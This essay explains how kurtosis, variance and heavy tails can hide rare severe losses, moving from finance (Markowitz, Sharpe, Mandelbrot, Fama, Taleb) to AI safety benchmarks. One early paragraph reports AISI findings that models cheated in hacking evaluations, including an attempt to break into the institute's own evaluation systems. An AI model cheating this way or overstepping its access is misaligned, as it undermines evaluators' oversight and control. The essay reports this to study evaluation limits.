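# Kurtosis, variance and rare severe failures: what average scores can hide in finance and in AI safety evaluation

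## The question and the basic terms

AI safety evaluation tests AI models for harmful or unreliable behaviour. Evaluators give a model a set of questions or tasks, score what it does and reduce the scores to a few figures, most often an average. Financial analysts know that such summaries can hide risk, because an investment can fluctuate very little for years and still carry a small chance of a ruinous loss. AI evaluation may have the same weakness, because two models can fail equally often but do very different amounts of harm.

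Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put the same factual questions to 21 language models (programs that answer in text). Every answer got a grade, from 0 for a correct one to 4 for one that is largely invented. Qwen3-Next-80B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was at least slightly wrong on 59.2% of the questions, and Mistral-Medium-3, from the French company Mistral, on 58.9%. The rates are so high partly because the set includes trap questions, meant to tempt a model into confident invention. On error rate alone there is nothing to choose between the two. The grades separate them, as these counts per million questions show:

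| Grade of the answer | Qwen3-Next-80B | Mistral-Medium-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any error (0.5 or more) | 592,000 | 589,000 |
| Moderate or worse (2 or more), such as the wrong year for a major event | 56,278 | 160,566 |
| Major or worse (3 or more), such as the wrong law cited in a legal answer | 3,252 | 7,574 |
| Major fabrication (4), such as an invented court case | 0 | 252 |

Both models mostly make small slips, but Mistral's makes major errors 2.3 times as often. The counts are scaled up from about 4,000 questions per model, so the major errors represent roughly 30 answers for Mistral's model and 13 for the other, and the 252 in the last row represents a single answer. Other language models graded the answers. In a check on 100 answers, they marked about five times as many as severe as a human rater did, and they overstated severity more for some models than for others. The true numbers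 are therefore probably lower, and some of the gap between the two models may come from the grading. Even with these caveats, the error rate doesn't show how severe the errors are, because it counts a wrong date and an invented court ruling equally.

### Failure rate, severity and benchmark score

A model's *failure rate* is the share of cases in which it fails, regardless of how much harm results. *Severity* is how much harm a single failure does, measured on a stated scale. Both affect risk, which Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

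The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asks them to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system by hacking within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* gives the percentage of runs in which each model tried to get round those rules. Some models searched the internet for the solution, and others attacked systems unrelated to the task. In one case, on a task that a configuration error had made impossible, a model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. That run adds no more to the percentage than a run in which a model searched the web for the solution. AISI also warns that more capable models could do more damage when they cheat, even without cheating more often.

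Severity is harder to measure than a failure rate because someone has to choose a scale for it. On Wang's scale, a wrong middle name gets a 1 and an invented statute gets a 4. Nobody has established that the invented statute does four times as much harm, or that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Most test builders avoid this problem by not grading severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found only 36 that distinguish levels of severity, 14 of which give a principled reason for their levels.

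A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a rule for scoring them, which lets people compare models on equal terms. The *benchmark score* is a model's average result over those items, usually the share passed or failed. If a failed item counts as 1 and a passed item as 0, the average is the failure rate on that test. The failure rate in use may differ, because people ask other things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance, partly because a model may have been trained on the test items. The problem discussed here is a different one, and would remain even if the test items were a perfect sample of what users ask.

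### Mean, variance and volatility

The *distribution* of an outcome describes all the values it takes and how often it takes each. The table above gives part of the distribution of severity for two models. Full distributions are hard to compare across dozens of models or investments, so people summarise each one, usually with one number for its centre and one for its spread.

The *mean* is the ordinary average. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose a model gives five answers with severities 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3. The mean is 1. The distances from the mean are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 2, and their squares are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 4. The squares add up to 6, so the variance is 6/5, or 1.2. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance, here about 1.1. It is easier to read than the variance because it is in the same units as the severities.

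Squaring gives distant values extra weight, so the one answer of severity 3 supplies four of the six units in that sum. Variance is therefore sensitive to extreme outcomes, and anyone who claims that it hides them has to explain how. Statisticians call variance the second moment about the mean because it uses the second power of the distances. Kurtosis, which people often use to measure the extremes of a distribution, is based on the fourth moment.

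In finance, the outcome is the return, the percentage by which an investment gains or loses value over a day, a month or a year. *Volatility* is the standard deviation of returns. A fund whose monthly returns all lie close to their average has low volatility, which many investors take as a sign of low risk.

### The argument

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, apply this vocabulary to AI almost unchanged. They gave eleven models 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three language models judge the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and unreliable information. From the combined harm scores, they computed each model's average, its "volatility", and its average over the worst 5% of prompts. They argue that models with similar averages can differ widely in their worst results.

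The paper's summary table gives its argument less support than it needs. Ranking the eleven models by average score gives the same order as ranking them by the worst 5%, except that two neighbours, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, swap places. Gemini averages 0.46 overall and 3.50 in the worst 5%, while Claude averages 0.45 and 3.78. A cautious buyer who looked only at the overall averages would have made nearly the same choices.

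So the worry can be reasonable in principle and still make little difference to a given set of models. It helps to take it apart. The argument has four premises:

1. A low average and a small spread are compatible with rare, grave losses.
2. AI safety evaluations report chiefly averages and spreads.
3. The severity of AI failures is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.
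4. The tests in use are too small to show the tail, the stretch of the distribution where the rare extremes lie.

The conclusion drawn from them is that reported figures can make a dangerous model look safe.

Premise 1 follows from arithmetic. Suppose a loss of size *s* occurs with probability *p*, and nothing goes wrong otherwise. The mean loss is *ps*, and the variance is *ps*² − (*ps*)², which is close to *ps*² when *p* is small. However large the loss is, both the mean and the variance can be arbitrarily small if the loss is rare enough.

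In a hypothetical example on Wang's scale, a model that gives 999 faultless answers and one major fabrication, graded 4, has a mean severity of 0.004 and a standard deviation of about 0.13. A sloppy model that gives 936 faultless answers and 64 with trivial slips, graded 0.5, has a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of about 0.12. The sloppy model looks eight times worse on average and has about the same spread, even though it makes no major fabrications. This result depends on the scale stopping at 4. If the fabrication counted as 400, it would raise the first model's standard deviation to nearly 13, which nobody could overlook, provided the fabrication appeared in the data.

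Premise 2 describes what evaluators publish. Zhou (2026) writes in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that almost every benchmark of the safety or quality of language models reports a mean. Similarly, Yu and colleagues found that 166 of their 210 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or wholly on the share of items passed or failed. Spreads are less common than the premise suggests, since by their account benchmarks typically give a single estimate with no margin of uncertainty. When a report does give a "±", it can mean several different quantities, not all of which describe how harm varies from one case to the next.

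Published measurements disagree on whether severity is heavy-tailed (premise 3). Wang reports tails heavier than exponential in 17 of the 21 models. Zhou measured the toxicity of four models' replies and found light tails after correcting for the scorer's upper limit of 1.

Premise 4 depends on the difference in scale between testing and deployment. Test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), while deployed models handle billions a day. Suppose a model fails severely on one in a million queries, at random. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99.9% chance of missing the failure. If the test misses it and the model makes no other errors, every item scores 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. At a billion queries a day, the same model would fail severely about a thousand times a day.

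In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note that a failure with probability *p* is expected to occur *Np* times in *N* independent samples, so rarer failures leave proportionally less evidence. They studied answers that run on far too long and answers that repeat endlessly, which waste computing power but endanger nobody. They chose these behaviours as examples of failures that ordinary prompts seldom trigger and average results do not reveal.

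Small tests can still provide useful evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works out how much a test result should change anyone's mind about a model, including results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures. For harms above a calculable frequency, a modest-sized benchmark with no failures is good evidence of safety, and stronger evidence than a single reproduced failure would be of danger. Below that frequency, no benchmark of feasible size is enough, at least if it only counts failures on fixed questions. The paper's audit of eight sets of tests found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Whether Premise 4 holds therefore depends on the harm. A test large enough to measure how often a chatbot insults people may be far too small to measure how often it helps someone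 build a weapon.

Yu and colleagues warn that strong benchmark results can create a false sense of security, which is close to the argument's conclusion. Their reasons are broader, though, and include dangers that no test item covers.

The conclusion is also modest, since it concerns what reported figures *can* hide. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are enough to support it, because a grave, rare failure that is absent from the test will not show in the average, whatever the shape of the tail. Premise 3 affects how much this matters. Failures much worse than those already seen usually add little to the total harm if the tail is light, because they are so improbable. If the tail is heavy, they can make up a large part of the total, and an average harm computed without them could be far too low.

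## What kurtosis measures and what it misses

Very different distributions can have the same variance. Analysts often use kurtosis to tell them apart because it gives much more weight than variance does to values far from the mean. This works in many cases, but kurtosis is hard to estimate from data, and a high value does not necessarily mean that a distribution has a heavy tail.

### The fourth power

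To compute the kurtosis of a set of values, take each value's distance from the mean, raise it to the fourth power, average the results and divide by the variance squared:

kurtosis = average of (value − mean)⁴ / variance²

The five answers from the earlier example, with severities 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3, have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.2. The fourth powers of their distances from the mean are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 16, which average 3.6. Dividing by the square of the variance, 1.2², gives a kurtosis of 2.5. The answer of severity 3 contributes 16 of the 18 units in the sum of fourth powers, compared with 4 of the 6 in the sum of squares used for the variance.

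Dividing by the variance squared removes the units, so kurtosis is a pure number. Measuring each value's distance from the mean in standard deviations and then averaging the fourth powers gives the same result. A value half a standard deviation from the mean adds 1/16 to the sum of fourth powers, a value one standard deviation away adds 1, and a value ten standard deviations away adds 10,000.

Kurtosis is usually compared with that of the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. Every normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, so many authors and programs subtract 3 and report the *excess kurtosis*, often calling it simply "kurtosis". Microsoft Excel's KURT function does this, as Vidmar and Vratanar (2025) point out in *Severe problems with kurtosis*. The lowest possible kurtosis is 1 (an excess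 of −2), and *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a fair coin toss as the case that reaches it.

### Same variance, different kurtosis

Two bets, X and Y, both have an average result of zero. Bet X wins or loses $1 with equal probability. Bet Y wins $10 or loses $10 with probability 0.005 each, and produces nothing the other 99% of the time.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Possible results | +1 or −1 | 0, +10 or −10 |
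| Variance | 1 | 0.01 × 10² = 1 |
| Average fourth power | 1 | 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100 |
| Kurtosis | 1 | 100 |

Both bets have a standard deviation of $1, so in finance they count as equally volatile. Someone who takes bet Y once a day loses once every 200 days on average, but each loss is ten times as large as any loss from X. Y belongs to a family of distributions that Forré (2026) uses in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* to show that kurtosis has no upper limit. If a quantity equals *a* or −*a* with probability *p* each, and 0 otherwise, its kurtosis is 1/(2*p*), so halving the probability of the extremes doubles the kurtosis.

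In 1986 the statistician J. J. A. Moors proposed another way to read kurtosis, as a measure of how much the squared distances from the mean differ from one another. Variance is the average of those squared distances. When distances are measured in standard deviations, kurtosis is exactly 1 plus the variance of their squares. For X the square is always 1, so its variance is 0 and the kurtosis is 1. For Y the square is usually 0 and occasionally 100.

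Kurtosis therefore indicates how far one can trust a measured variance. In a large sample of *n* independent values, the standard error of the variance is roughly the variance times √((kurtosis − 1)/*n*). For 100 draws from Y, the standard error is about 1, as large as the variance itself. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) likewise describes the fourth moment as expressing how stable the second moment is.

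Y is also the worst case at ten standard deviations when only the mean and variance are known. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*t*² of any distribution lies *t* or more standard deviations from its mean. At ten standard deviations the limit is 1%, and Y reaches it. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, worked out how much a cap on kurtosis lowers such limits. If the kurtosis is at most 3, no more than about 0.02% of the distribution can lie ten or more standard deviations from the mean. Under the same cap, a loss that occurs with probability 1% can be at most 3.88 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 9.95 without the cap. A cap of 100 doesn't lower the limit at ten standard deviations, because Y's kurtosis is within that cap.

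These are large gains in knowledge, but they require knowing the true distribution's kurtosis. A sample estimate is much less informative.

### The peakedness error

For most of the twentieth century, students learned that kurtosis measures how pointed the top of a distribution is. The idea comes from the English statistician Karl Pearson, who introduced the "degree of kurtosis" in 1905. According to *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* (Liang, Wei and colleagues, 2008), Pearson meant the flatness of a symmetric distribution's top compared with a normal distribution of the same variance. He called flat-topped distributions *platykurtic* and less flat-topped ones *leptokurtic*. Both words are still used for distributions with negative and positive excess kurtosis, respectively.

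William Gosset, who published as "Student", correctly wrote in 1927 that leptokurtic curves have longer tails than the normal curve and platykurtic curves have shorter ones. He added a drawing of a platypus and two kangaroos as a memory aid. Vidmar and Vratanar suspect that the drawing helped spread the opposite belief.

Statisticians were publishing objections to interpreting kurtosis as peakedness by 1970, but the objections had little effect on teaching. *Statistics for Machine Learning with Mathematica Applications* (2023) still defines kurtosis as the degree of peakedness. It adds that positive kurtosis indicates too few observations in the tails, which is backwards. *EEG-based stress classification using time-domain features and segmentation techniques* also defines kurtosis as peakedness. Even Liang and colleagues, who explain the role of the tails at length, end by calling kurtosis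 a measure of outliers or of peakedness.

Westfall (2014) argues in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P* that kurtosis has only one unambiguous meaning, which concerns how extreme the tails are. For a sample, that means outliers already in the data. For a probability distribution, it means a propensity to produce them. He also argues that one can learn virtually nothing about the shape of the peak from kurtosis.

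He reasons that values near the peak add little to the total because they usually lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Their distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, is below 1, and its fourth power is smaller still. In a normal distribution, the central 68% of values supply less than 4% of the kurtosis, while the 4.6% of values beyond two standard deviations supply 55%.

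Kurtosis does not reliably show how sharply peaked a distribution is. If a number is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, squared, and made positive or negative with equal probability, the density of the results is infinite at zero. This peak is sharper than any normal distribution's, yet the kurtosis is 2.78, slightly below the normal distribution's 3. In another distribution, 999 results in 1,000 fall evenly between −1 and 1, and the remaining one is +20 or −20. The top of this distribution is flat, but its kurtosis is about 298.

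The old reading survived partly because peaks and tails often do grow together. Balanda and MacGillivray (1988), in *Kurtosis*, prefer to define the concept vaguely, as a movement of probability from a distribution's "shoulders" (the regions around one standard deviation from the mean) into its centre and tails. Liang and colleagues explain that moving values from the shoulders into the tails increases the variance, so other values must move towards the centre to keep the variance the same. They give seven small datasets, each with a mean of 10 and a variance of about 25. In the one with the lowest kurtosis, half the values are 5 and half are 15. In the one with the highest, twenty of the 22 values are exactly 10, and the other two have to lie at −6.6 and 26.6 to keep the variance near 25.

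Westfall's reading is more useful for judging risk, because a high kurtosis guarantees that some values lie far from the mean but implies nothing certain about the peak. If the kurtosis is *k*, some values must lie at least √*k* standard deviations from the mean. Y has a kurtosis of 100, so this minimum is 10 standard deviations, which is exactly where its extremes are. The guarantee is often weak, though. A kurtosis of 3 implies only that some values lie at least 1.7 standard deviations from the mean.

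### Direction and size

Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each deviation from the mean, which removes the sign, so a gain and a loss equally far from the mean count equally. *Inference for Quantile Measures of Kurtosis, Peakedness and Tail-weight* (2014) lists sign among the things that do not affect kurtosis. Suppose a lottery ticket costs $1 and pays $100 with probability 1/100. The buyer usually loses $1 and occasionally gains $99, and the seller's results are the reverse. The kurtosis is about 98 for both, although only the seller risks a large loss.

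*Skewness* distinguishes the buyer's bet from the seller's. It is the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the standard deviation cubed. Cubing preserves the sign of each distance, so skewness is positive when the long tail lies above the mean and negative when it lies below. The buyer's skewness is +9.85 and the seller's is −9.85. *A consistent approach to the genotype encoding problem* gives a rule of thumb that a distribution is roughly symmetric if its skewness is between −0.5 and 0.5. But skewness is exactly 0 for bet Y, because the rare win cancels the rare loss. Measures that use only the bad outcomes, such as expected shortfall (the average loss within a stated worst share of cases), avoid this cancellation.

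Direction matters less when the outcome is the severity of an AI model's failures, because severity cannot fall below 0 and so every distant extreme is a harm. But this lopsidedness inflates kurtosis, which, as Vidmar and Vratanar note, can never be lower than the skewness squared plus 1. If nearly all answers score 0 and a few score higher, the skewness is large and the kurtosis must be too, even if the worst answer does trivial harm.

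Kurtosis also does not measure the size of a loss, because it stays the same when every value is multiplied by a constant. Bet Y has a kurtosis of 100 whether the stakes are ten cents or ten million dollars. The hypothetical model with one major fabrication in 1,000 answers has a kurtosis of 998 whether the fabrication is graded 4 or 400, and the same would be true if the error were a trivial slip graded 0.5. On any score that takes only two values, kurtosis depends only on how often each value occurs.

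Kurtosis can even be lower for a bet with more frequent severe losses. If bet Y won or lost $10 in 5% of rounds instead of 1%, still split equally between wins and losses, the $10 loss would be five times as common. The variance would rise from 1 to 5, but the kurtosis would fall from 100 to 20. This happens because kurtosis measures extremes relative to the standard deviation, which the more frequent $10 outcomes increase. Anyone comparing two investments or two AI models therefore needs at least the variance as well as the kurtosis.

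### Fewer moderate deviations

Moderately large deviations can be less common in a distribution with high kurtosis than in a normal distribution, though people often take high kurtosis to mean that all large deviations are more common. The table compares X and Y with a normal distribution, all with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of results more than … from the mean | X | Normal | Y |
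|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 0% | 31.7% | 1% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0% | 4.6% | 1% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0% | 0.27% | 1% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0% | 0.00006% | 1% |

Y exceeds two standard deviations less than a quarter as often as the normal distribution does, so a risk manager who counted breaches of that threshold would judge Y less risky. Y produces more breaches than the normal distribution only at thresholds above about 2.6 standard deviations, and the gap widens enormously as the threshold rises.

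Smoother distributions show a milder version of the same pattern. *Probability-Weighting Functions for Normal Tempered-Stable Laws* (2026) finds that, when two distributions have equal variance, the heavier-tailed one has more probability in the centre and the far tails, and less in the shoulders. According to Taleb, as tails grow fatter in financial markets, the share of results within one standard deviation of the mean rises from 68% to between 75% and 95%.

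The deficit extends further out in some distributions than in others. Student's *t* distribution is a common bell-shaped distribution whose tails are set by a number called its "degrees of freedom". With five degrees of freedom, it has a kurtosis of 9. When its variance is 1, about 25% of its values lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, compared with 32% for the normal. Beyond two standard deviations, it has slightly more values than the normal, 4.9% against 4.6%. Y is an extreme case, but for both distributions, a long run without moderate losses is weak evidence against a large one.

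### What a sample can show

The calculations for X and Y use known probabilities, but an analyst with real data has only a sample, and its size limits how high its kurtosis can be. The maximum for *n* observations is *n* − 2 + 1/(*n* − 1), reached when all but one are identical. For example, a sample of nineteen numbers between 0 and 5 plus the number 999 has a kurtosis of 18.05, almost exactly the maximum for twenty values. Replacing 999 with 999 million would leave it at 18.05. A sample needs at least 102 values to have a kurtosis of 100, the true kurtosis of Y.

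Having enough values is not sufficient, as 100 draws from Y illustrate:

| Extreme results in the sample | Probability | Sample variance | Sample kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0 | undefined (0/0) |
| One | 37% | about 1 | 98 |
| Two | 18% | about 2 | 48 to 50 |
| Three or more | 8% | about 3 or more | lower still |

More than a third of such samples contain no sign of danger. A second extreme result should cause more alarm, but it halves the kurtosis. Real returns also vary slightly from day to day instead of staying at exactly zero. If that variation followed a bell curve, a sample without the rare event would have a tiny variance and a kurtosis near 3, and would look like the record of a safe investment.

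Vidmar and Vratanar measured this unreliability by simulation. They drew 100,000 samples at each of three sizes (30, 100 and 1,000) from five known distributions and compared the estimates with the true values. The estimates were worst for the lognormal distribution, a lopsided distribution in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed. Even with samples of 1,000, the great majority of its skewness and kurtosis estimates were far from the true values.

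They also computed confidence intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time, for 1,000 samples of 100 values each. For the lognormal distribution, none of the 1,000 intervals contained the true kurtosis. This was almost inevitable, because the true kurtosis is about 114 and the kurtosis of 100 values cannot exceed about 98.

Vidmar and Vratanar conclude that analysts should not compute kurtosis routinely, and report finding only two practical applications. That count looks too low, since Forré, for example, describes established methods that use kurtosis to separate mixed signals into their sources. In one of the two applications Vidmar and Vratanar found, Liang and colleagues recorded ground vibrations and computed the kurtosis of each block of 512 measurements. It stayed below 5 for trucks, tracked vehicles and background noise, and rose well above 5 when somebody walked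 past. Kurtosis works here because footsteps are short, sharp impulses that recur every second or so, which gives an observer many more chances to record them than a failure that happens once in a million queries.

### Heavy tails and the tail exponent

A *heavy* tail falls more slowly than that of an exponential distribution, in which each equal step outwards cuts the remaining probability by the same factor. If exponentially distributed losses average 1, a loss above any given level has a 37% chance of exceeding it by at least 1. With the standard type of heavy tail, that chance rises towards 100% as the level rises. *Extreme proxies for causal identification* (2026) includes this property in its definition of a *subexponential* distribution, which also requires that when the sum of two independent values is extremely large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it.

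Taleb illustrates the difference with height and wealth. If two randomly chosen people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, most likely each is about 2.05 metres tall. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000. When losses are distributed like wealth, ruin comes from a single event, but when they are distributed like height, it takes a series of bad events, which leaves time to react.

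The most important heavy-tailed distributions follow a *power law*, at least for large values. The probability of exceeding a value *x* is roughly proportional to *x*^(−α), where α (alpha) is the *tail exponent*. More exactly, the probability is *L*(*x*)·*x*^(−α), where the factor *L* hardly changes when a very large *x* is doubled. With an exponent of 1, doubling a loss halves the probability of exceeding it. With an exponent of 2 the probability falls to a quarter, and with an exponent of 4 to a sixteenth. In a normal distribution, doubling the distance from the mean from three to six standard deviations makes the probability about 1.4 million times smaller.

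Kurtosis and the heaviness of a tail are separate properties. Bet Y has a kurtosis of 100 but no tail beyond 10, so it is not heavy-tailed. Forré also gives an example of the reverse, in which 99.9% of values are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the other 0.1% come from a distribution with exponential tails on both sides. The kurtosis is only 1.99, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Yet at a distance of 4 from the centre, the density is about 310,000 times that of a normal distribution with the same variance. An exponential tail is not heavy in the strict sense, but it is far heavier than a normal one.

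Forré and Westfall don't really contradict each other. Westfall is concerned with how many standard deviations the outliers lie from the mean, while Forré describes how fast the probability of larger and larger values falls. Both matter to someone facing losses, but only the rate of decline indicates what might happen beyond the largest loss on record.

Kurtosis doesn't exist if the tail is heavy enough, specifically if the tail exponent α is 4 or less. It depends on the average fourth power of the losses, while the mean uses the first power and the variance the second. To check whether the average *k*th power is finite, we can split the tail into bands, each running from some size to double that size. From one band to the next, the probability shrinks by a factor of 2^α while the *k*th power of the loss grows by a factor of 2^*k*. If *k* is less than α, each band contributes less than the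 one before, and the total is finite. Otherwise the contributions never shrink, and the total is infinite.

| Tail exponent (α) | Mean | Variance | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | not finite | none | none |
| Above 1, up to 2 | finite | not finite | none |
| Above 2, up to 4 | finite | finite | not finite |
| Above 4 | finite | finite | finite |

Student's *t* distribution shows how kurtosis grows as the tail exponent α falls toward 4. Its tail exponent equals its degrees of freedom, and its kurtosis is 3 + 6/(α − 4) when α is above 4. The kurtosis is 4 for an exponent of 10, 9 for an exponent of 5, and 63 for an exponent of 4.1. It has no finite value when the exponent is 4 or below.

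A computer will still return a kurtosis for any sample whose values vary. If the true kurtosis is infinite, that number describes only the sample and tends to grow as data are added. With a tail exponent of 3, ten times as much data roughly doubles it. *Projection Diagnostics for Directional Asymmetry and Tail-Ratio Departure in Multivariate Data* (2026) therefore offers an alternative, a ratio built from quantiles, which are the values below which given shares of the data lie. This ratio can be used even when the fourth moment is infinite.

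Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, have finite moments of every order. The same is true of any bounded score, including a severity scale that stops at 4. The underlying harm can have infinite moments, but only if nothing limits how bad it can get.

### How much one day can count

A single day can substantially change the kurtosis of stock returns, even with decades of data. *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (Davies and Krämer, 2016) reports a kurtosis of 21.51 for 22,381 daily returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up to July 2015. The largest movement is a return of −0.229, from the crash of October 1987. Removing that day cuts the kurtosis to 15.37 but lowers the variance by less than 2%. Davies and Krämer stopped using kurtosis as a measure of heavy tails because of this sensitivity.

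Taleb ran a similar check across many markets, using the data available in August 2008. For each series, he took the largest fourth power of a daily return and divided it by the sum of all the fourth powers. In 10,000 observations from a normal distribution, the largest one should supply about 0.008 of the total, or 0.8%. These are ten of his fifteen results:

| Series | Years of data | Share of the fourth moment from one day |
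|---|---|---|
| Silver | 46 | 94% |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 79% |
| Crude oil | 26 | 79% |
| Heating oil | 31 | 74% |
| Nikkei (Japanese shares) | 23 | 72% |
| FTSE (British shares) | 25 | 54% |
| Japanese government bonds | 24 | 48% |
| Sugar | 48 | 30% |
| Yen | 38 | 27% |
| DAX (German shares) | 18 | 20% |

The normal benchmark is slightly higher for the shorter series, which have fewer than 10,000 days. It is about 1.5% for 4,000 days, and even the DAX is far above that. For silver, a single day accounts for almost all of the kurtosis over 46 years of trading.

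The 1987 crash supplies 79% of the fourth moment in Taleb's S&P 500 series but only about 31% in Davies and Krämer's. Taleb's series runs from 1952 to 2008, while Davies and Krämer's has enough trading days to reach back to the late 1920s, so it includes the large price swings of the Great Depression, which also add to the fourth moment. How exceptional the worst day looks therefore depends on where the record starts. Taleb gives a similar warning, expecting that data from another period would put different markets at the top of his table.

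He also draws a stronger conclusion, that the S&P 500 follows a power law whose fourth moment doesn't exist. Part of his evidence is the largest observation's share of the sample moment. If a moment is finite, that share should shrink towards zero as independent observations accumulate. For the S&P 500's fourth moment, it hadn't convincingly done so after about 16,000 days.

But calm and turbulent periods alternate, so daily returns are not independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Davies and Krämer divided their series into 76 stretches of constant volatility and rescaled the returns in each. The kurtosis fell from 21.51 to 4.50, not far above the normal distribution's 3, so most of the measured kurtosis may come from changes in volatility over time. Taleb himself accepts that a normal distribution with a changing variance can describe any finite sample. The records are stronger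 evidence that sample kurtosis is unreliable than that the true value is infinite.

Taleb cites an example from outside the markets, weekly US unemployment benefit claims, which economists had long considered a tractable series. The kurtosis of the weekly changes was about 8 until April 2020, when one new observation during the first wave of Covid-19 raised it to more than 550.

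## How low volatility can conceal large losses in finance

Investors usually judge a fund by its volatility, which is easier to estimate and work with than its kurtosis. Yet a fund can show low volatility for years and then lose most of its value. Sometimes the measured volatility is too low because the large loss has not happened yet. In other cases the measurement is accurate but gives little idea of how large the worst loss can be.

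### Why finance adopted volatility

In 1952 the American economist Harry Markowitz proposed that investors choose between portfolios by comparing the mean and the variance of their returns. Variance has a practical advantage here, because an investor can calculate it for a whole portfolio from its parts. If half the money is in investment A and half in B, then

variance of the portfolio = ¼ variance of A + ¼ variance of B + ½ covariance of A and B

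The covariance measures how closely A and B move together. If each has a volatility of 4% and they are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the portfolio's volatility is only 2.8%. Calculating the volatility of a portfolio of 100 investments requires 100 variances and 4,950 covariances. Its kurtosis depends on about 4.4 million different averages, which nobody could have estimated reliably.

Another reason for relying on volatility was the assumption that returns are normally distributed. A day's price change is the sum of many small changes from one transaction to the next. If these are independent, follow the same distribution and have a finite variance, their sum is approximately normal. Around 1900, the French mathematician Louis Bachelier built a theory of prices on normally distributed changes. If returns are normal, the mean and standard deviation determine the probability of a loss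 of any size.

In 1966 William Sharpe, another American economist, combined return and volatility in a single figure for comparing fund managers:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − return on a safe asset) / volatility

A fund that earns 10% a year with a volatility of 12%, when safe government debt pays 4%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. An investor who borrows at the safe rate to double the stake doubles both the extra return and the volatility, so the ratio stays the same. Investors can therefore use it to compare cautious and aggressive funds. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) gives the S&P 500's annual ratio as 0.45 from 1926 to 2000.

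### Cotton prices and Dow Jones shares

Price data had never fitted the normal curve well. The British statistician Maurice Kendall found some weekly price changes so large that he left them out of his later tests. Fama (1965) objected in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices* that investors can't ignore such changes, because they affect investors' wealth.

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had already argued that the theory should include the extremes. *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices* (Mandelbrot, 1963) plotted the frequency of cotton price changes against their size, with both on logarithmic scales. On such a graph, a power-law tail forms a straight line whose slope gives the tail exponent. Daily changes from 1900 to 1905 and from 1944 to 1958, and monthly changes from 1880 to 1940, all fitted an exponent of about 1.7, low enough to make the variance infinite. As an infinite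 variance would imply, the measured variance of cotton prices did not stabilize even in a sample of more than a thousand days.

Mandelbrot proposed replacing the normal distribution with a wider family, the *stable Paretian* distributions. Adding independent values from one of these gives a distribution of the same shape, so daily, weekly and monthly price changes should differ only in scale. The normal distribution is the limiting case, with an exponent of 2, and the only member with finite variance. In *The 1963 Model of Price Change*, Mandelbrot later explained that "certain" in the original paper's title meant "not necessarily all", so he was not claiming that every price behaves like cotton.

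Fama tested the idea on the thirty large companies of the Dow Jones Industrial Average, using daily prices from about the end of 1957 to September 1962. He counted how often each share moved by more than a given number of its own standard deviations. These are the totals for all thirty:

| Distance from the mean | Days expected under a normal distribution | Days observed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 standard deviations | 1,787 | 2,058 |
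| More than 3 | 106 | 448 |
| More than 4 | 2.5 | 120 |
| More than 5 | 0.02 | 45 |

If returns were normally distributed, a single share would move by more than five standard deviations about once in 7,000 years. Fama found such a move every three to four years. The 45 moves are probably not independent, since the whole market moved sharply on 28 and 29 May 1962, but the gap is far too large to be explained by this.

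In Fama's figures, AT&T had the lowest volatility of the thirty companies, about 1.0% a day. Yet its worst day, a fall of about 10%, was worse than that of any other company except Sears and United Aircraft. Union Carbide had almost the same volatility as AT&T, but its worst day was a fall of only about 4.5%. One day per company is weak evidence about the true tails, but ranking these shares by volatility would have given no warning of the difference.

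For most of the shares, Fama estimated a tail exponent below 2, with an average close to 1.90. He advised researchers to avoid variance in such cases and use steadier measures, such as the average absolute distance from the mean. He also warned that stop-loss orders, which instruct a broker to sell once a price falls to a set level, may fail to limit losses in a market with such heavy tails. A large fall tends to happen very quickly, and the broker may find no buyers until the price is well below the set level.

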